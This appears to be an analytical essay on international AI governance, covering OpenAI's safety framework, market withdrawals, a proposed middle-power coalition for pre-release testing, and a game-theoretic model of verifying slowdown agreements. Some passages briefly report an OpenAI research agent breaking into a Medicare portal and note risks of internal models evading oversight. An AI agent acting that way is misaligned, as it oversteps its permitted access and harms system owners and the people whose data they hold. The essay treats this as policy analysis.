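It is weaker evidence that either law changed what OpenAI does. The company had its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, before either law's duties took effect. OpenAI (2026) says this is still the foundation of its approach, including any practices that go beyond the law. The new framework covers what OpenAI calls "baseline legal requirements". Its section on manipulation, the main European addition, is also the least developed. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely mainly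 on monitoring after release.

About three weeks after OpenAI published the framework, one of the company's research agents broke into the Medicare portal, which exposed the framework's limits. Its risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has released, but cover internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they evade oversight. The framework also commits OpenAI to consider whether an incident calls for outreach beyond what the law requires, yet Australia heard nothing until September. Legal standards spread much more to the product that people in Brazil use than to the experiments that can reach their computers.

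AI labs differ in how much of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI they accept. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

#### Products withheld from a market

A company that dislikes a rule can keep its product out of the market. Fritz and Giardini, who run a project that tracks digital policy, gave several examples in 2024. Meta had delayed AI tools in the EU because of regulatory concerns, and Apple was holding back its AI features there because of competition law. OpenAI had left China, and Apple had removed generative AI apps from its Chinese store.

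These cases show that companies can choose to treat regions differently, but they provide little evidence about safety rules for frontier models. Apple's complaint in Europe was about competition law, and OpenAI's exit from China had at least as much to do with American security concerns as with Chinese regulation. Apple and Meta also launched their AI products in Europe in 2025, so Europeans lost months of access, a real loss but a much smaller one than never getting the products.

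#### Seventy requirements in eleven rulebooks

The Brussels effect has a second form, in which foreign legislators copy European law. Fritz and Giardini's research helps check whether this is happening. They read 11 national AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph, coded 70 requirements, and matched each to one of the OECD's AI principles, which 47 governments had endorsed. If countries were copying one model, the requirements should have looked alike.

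Governments gave the principles different weights, with fairness accounting for over 30% of China's requirements and 15% of the EU's. They also used different tools for the same principle. Both China and the EU promote fairness through rules on discrimination and data protection, but China adds content moderation while the EU adds human oversight. Even when they used the same tool, the details differed. For example, China's ban on discrimination covers prices set by recommendation algorithms, while the EU bans social scoring and requires checks for bias in high-risk systems.

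So governments agreed on principles, which imposed no burden, and diverged when they wrote binding rules for companies. The study is old, and it covered general AI laws, some only proposed. Rules for frontier models may be converging more. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a Geneva security centre, finds that governments worry about the same four dangers OpenAI's framework covers. It adds that South Korea, China and a draft US bill all single out models trained with around 10^26 operations, and that most governments want testing before release.

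The article overstates the agreement on testing. A June 2026 executive order created a US scheme in which developers can voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days of government tests, focused on cybersecurity. China requires models to be tested for forbidden content before release. A model could pass both sets of tests and still help someone make a virus. Chinese technical standards do cover extreme risks, but a shared threshold only determines which models get attention, without settling what happens to them.

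Fritz and Giardini warn that a company with an incident may spend its time on notifications instead of repairs, because each country wants different details by a different deadline. They would rather governments match up their rules, as Singapore and the United States have done with two voluntary frameworks, than adopt one worldwide rulebook. For incidents, GCSP suggests a shared definition and a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, the same as New York's. That would add little burden, and it would be much more useful to a country like Australia if the reports also went to the government of the affected country.

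### A coalition of smaller powers

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argued in October 2026 that countries without frontier labs could try to create a Brussels effect together. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their commentary. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to open their combined market only to companies that accept pre-release tests and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system. LaForge and Orr hope for an agreed agenda by the Geneva AI summit in June 2027, and say that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency.

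A coalition's leverage over a lab comes from the revenue the lab would lose by leaving all the member countries. In an invented example, a lab earns $100 million a year in each of six countries, and the coalition's standard would cost it $300 million a year. If one country imposed the standard alone, the lab would leave and lose $100 million a year, but if all six did, it would comply because leaving would cost it $600 million. It would still comply if two countries dropped out of the coalition, but not if four did.

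Delay may hurt a lab more than the testing itself. If the lab had to hold back a model everywhere for two months, it might prefer to lose the coalition's business. More likely, it would release the model immediately in the United States and later in the coalition. Coalition members would get a safer product late, and in the meantime a criminal in a third country could use the untested version against them.

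The proposal also differs from the Montreal Protocol, whose trade ban hurts countries that stay outside. LaForge and Orr's condition hurts companies instead, so a government loses nothing by leaving the coalition. It may even gain, because labs could offer it earlier access while it still benefits from the tests they run for the remaining members. To keep its members, the coalition needs benefits that only they receive. The shared testing facilities and incident reports could provide these, which makes them more important than they look in the proposal.

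Conditions on a product would also not cover the Medicare agent, because nobody was selling it. A coalition that wants protection from labs' internal experiments has to make market access depend on how the whole company behaves, with audits of its internal systems. Labs would resist this much more than a product test.

Some middle powers have more leverage as chip suppliers than as consumer markets. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply machines and parts essential to building the most advanced AI chips. Forethought, a research group, considers a deal in which allies keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them access to frontier AI. It also raises the possibility that allies could, much later, demand "kill switches" on American data centres to make sure Washington keeps its word. That seems very unlikely, but the basic trade is realistic. Governments would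 probably use it to secure their own access to frontier AI before using it to secure safety tests for everyone.

The United States can also retaliate. It cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models overnight in June 2026, and Trump has threatened tariffs over digital rules that affect American companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* favours a modest collective effort that preserves choice and bargaining power without confronting either superpower. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, similarly recommends small partnerships between countries with complementary strengths.

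Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that safety advocates should focus on middle powers' national interests instead of global governance. This is good advice about persuasion, and it needn't conflict with a coalition, because a government that wants warning of break-ins to its own systems has a national interest in shared incident reports. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that middle powers are now responsible for safety frameworks because the superpowers have put their own interests first. That may be a reason for middle powers to try, but it doesn't give them any more leverage.

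Most of this depends on whether the EU joins. Its membership would make the coalition's market much larger and let members start from the EU Code, which several labs already follow. Members could then add only what the Code lacks, such as reports to governments outside the EU.

### Verification and the first defector

Standards that are easy to meet need little checking. A promise to slow down needs more, because a state that secretly breaks it might win the AI race. Aarne and Petrie (2025) work out in *Part III* when states would keep such a promise.

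In their model, two powers have an agreement and each could secretly break it. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one side cheats, the agreement collapses into a race, which ends in catastrophe with probability p. Otherwise the side that cheated first wins with probability q and gets U. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither side gains by cheating if

U × (1 − p) × q < 1.

Better verification lowers q. If the other side notices cheating at once, the race is nearly even and q is close to 50%. If cheating stays hidden for a year, q may be much higher. The table gives the highest q at which the agreement still holds.

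| Value of winning (U) | Risk of catastrophe in a race (p) | Highest safe chance of winning for a cheat (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 40% | Any |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

Aarne and Petrie consider the second row reasonable. In that case, a cheater would need odds of about three to one, and quick detection should keep them from getting those odds. But if winning is worth twice as much as cooperating and the risk is 10%, even a small head start is enough to break the agreement.

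The model somewhat overstates how stable agreements are because it treats losing to a rival as no better than everyone dying, and most governments would rather lose. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the second row falls from 74% to about 68%.

The country that is ahead also has less reason to sign. With U still at 1.5, if the United States thought it had an 80% chance of winning, it would prefer an equal agreement only if the risk of catastrophe in a race was above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the country behind could offer concessions to make signing worthwhile.

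#### Which agreement tempts a cheat least?

Aarne and Petrie compare two designs, both based on a proposed security processor inside each AI chip. In one, the processor only reports what the chip has been doing. In the other, it also blocks forbidden work.

Chips that block prohibited uses may give the first defector a larger advantage than chips that only report them. A state that found a way around the blocks could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. With reporting, the rivals could respond as soon as they noticed, so the defector's advantage would be smaller. But everyone would then have a large stock of unrestricted chips, and the agreement could collapse into a very fast race. Fear of that race might itself discourage cheating.

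#### Sacks's objection

Trump's adviser David Sacks objects that the United States can't verify a Chinese promise to slow down. In the model's terms, he is claiming that q is high.

He is largely right about today's technology. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't see what its chips are computing. The processors that Aarne and Petrie describe would need a design that rival states trust, inspectors in the factories and a register of chips, none of which exists on the necessary scale. Older chips without the processor would remain in use for years.

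The objection is weaker as a prediction. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices to look for tampering. If a state had compromised 100 devices, inspectors would have about a 10% chance of finding one. The chance would be 63% with 1,000 compromised devices and over 99% with 5,000. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, so inspectors could probably catch a secret training programme that relied on tampered devices, but not one that used unregistered chips. They would probably miss a small operation, and a single compromised device might be enough to leak a powerful model.

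Sacks's argument also doesn't rule out every agreement with China. If American agents break into Chinese systems, Beijing can compare the intrusions it finds with the warnings it received and learn over time whether the channel works. The military understanding is harder to check than a limit on training, because whether a human took part in a decision depends on software and procedures that armed forces keep secret. Governments reached that understanding anyway, presumably because they would lose little if the other side ignored it.

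### Are the accepted standards mainly the cheap ones?

Rival states have so far accepted only AI arrangements that don't require either of them to delay a model or let foreign inspectors in. After Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

Labs have accepted somewhat more than states. Following the EU Code requires staff and testing, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access. But compliance costs little compared with training a model, and signing the Code gives a lab a simpler way to meet duties it would have under the AI Act anyway. Costlier restraint, such as the pauses of 2026, came from individual decisions rather than shared standards.

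This pattern may arise because governments refuse to pay for safety that partly benefits foreigners, as Barrett's theory predicts, or because they are starting with easy steps and intend to go further. GCSP's article takes the second view, noting that cooperation on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical measures. Those precedents are real, but they include only cases that succeeded. The US–China AI dialogue of May 2024 was also a narrow first step. Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons six months later, but the two countries held no further official AI dialogue for more than two years.

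A standard that is easy to adopt can still be valuable. A treaty achieves nothing if it contains only rules that each country would adopt without an agreement. An incident channel is also easy to set up, but neither country can create one alone. If it prevents one retaliation for a break-in that no government ordered, it will have helped people in third countries more than most of the declarations their own governments signed.
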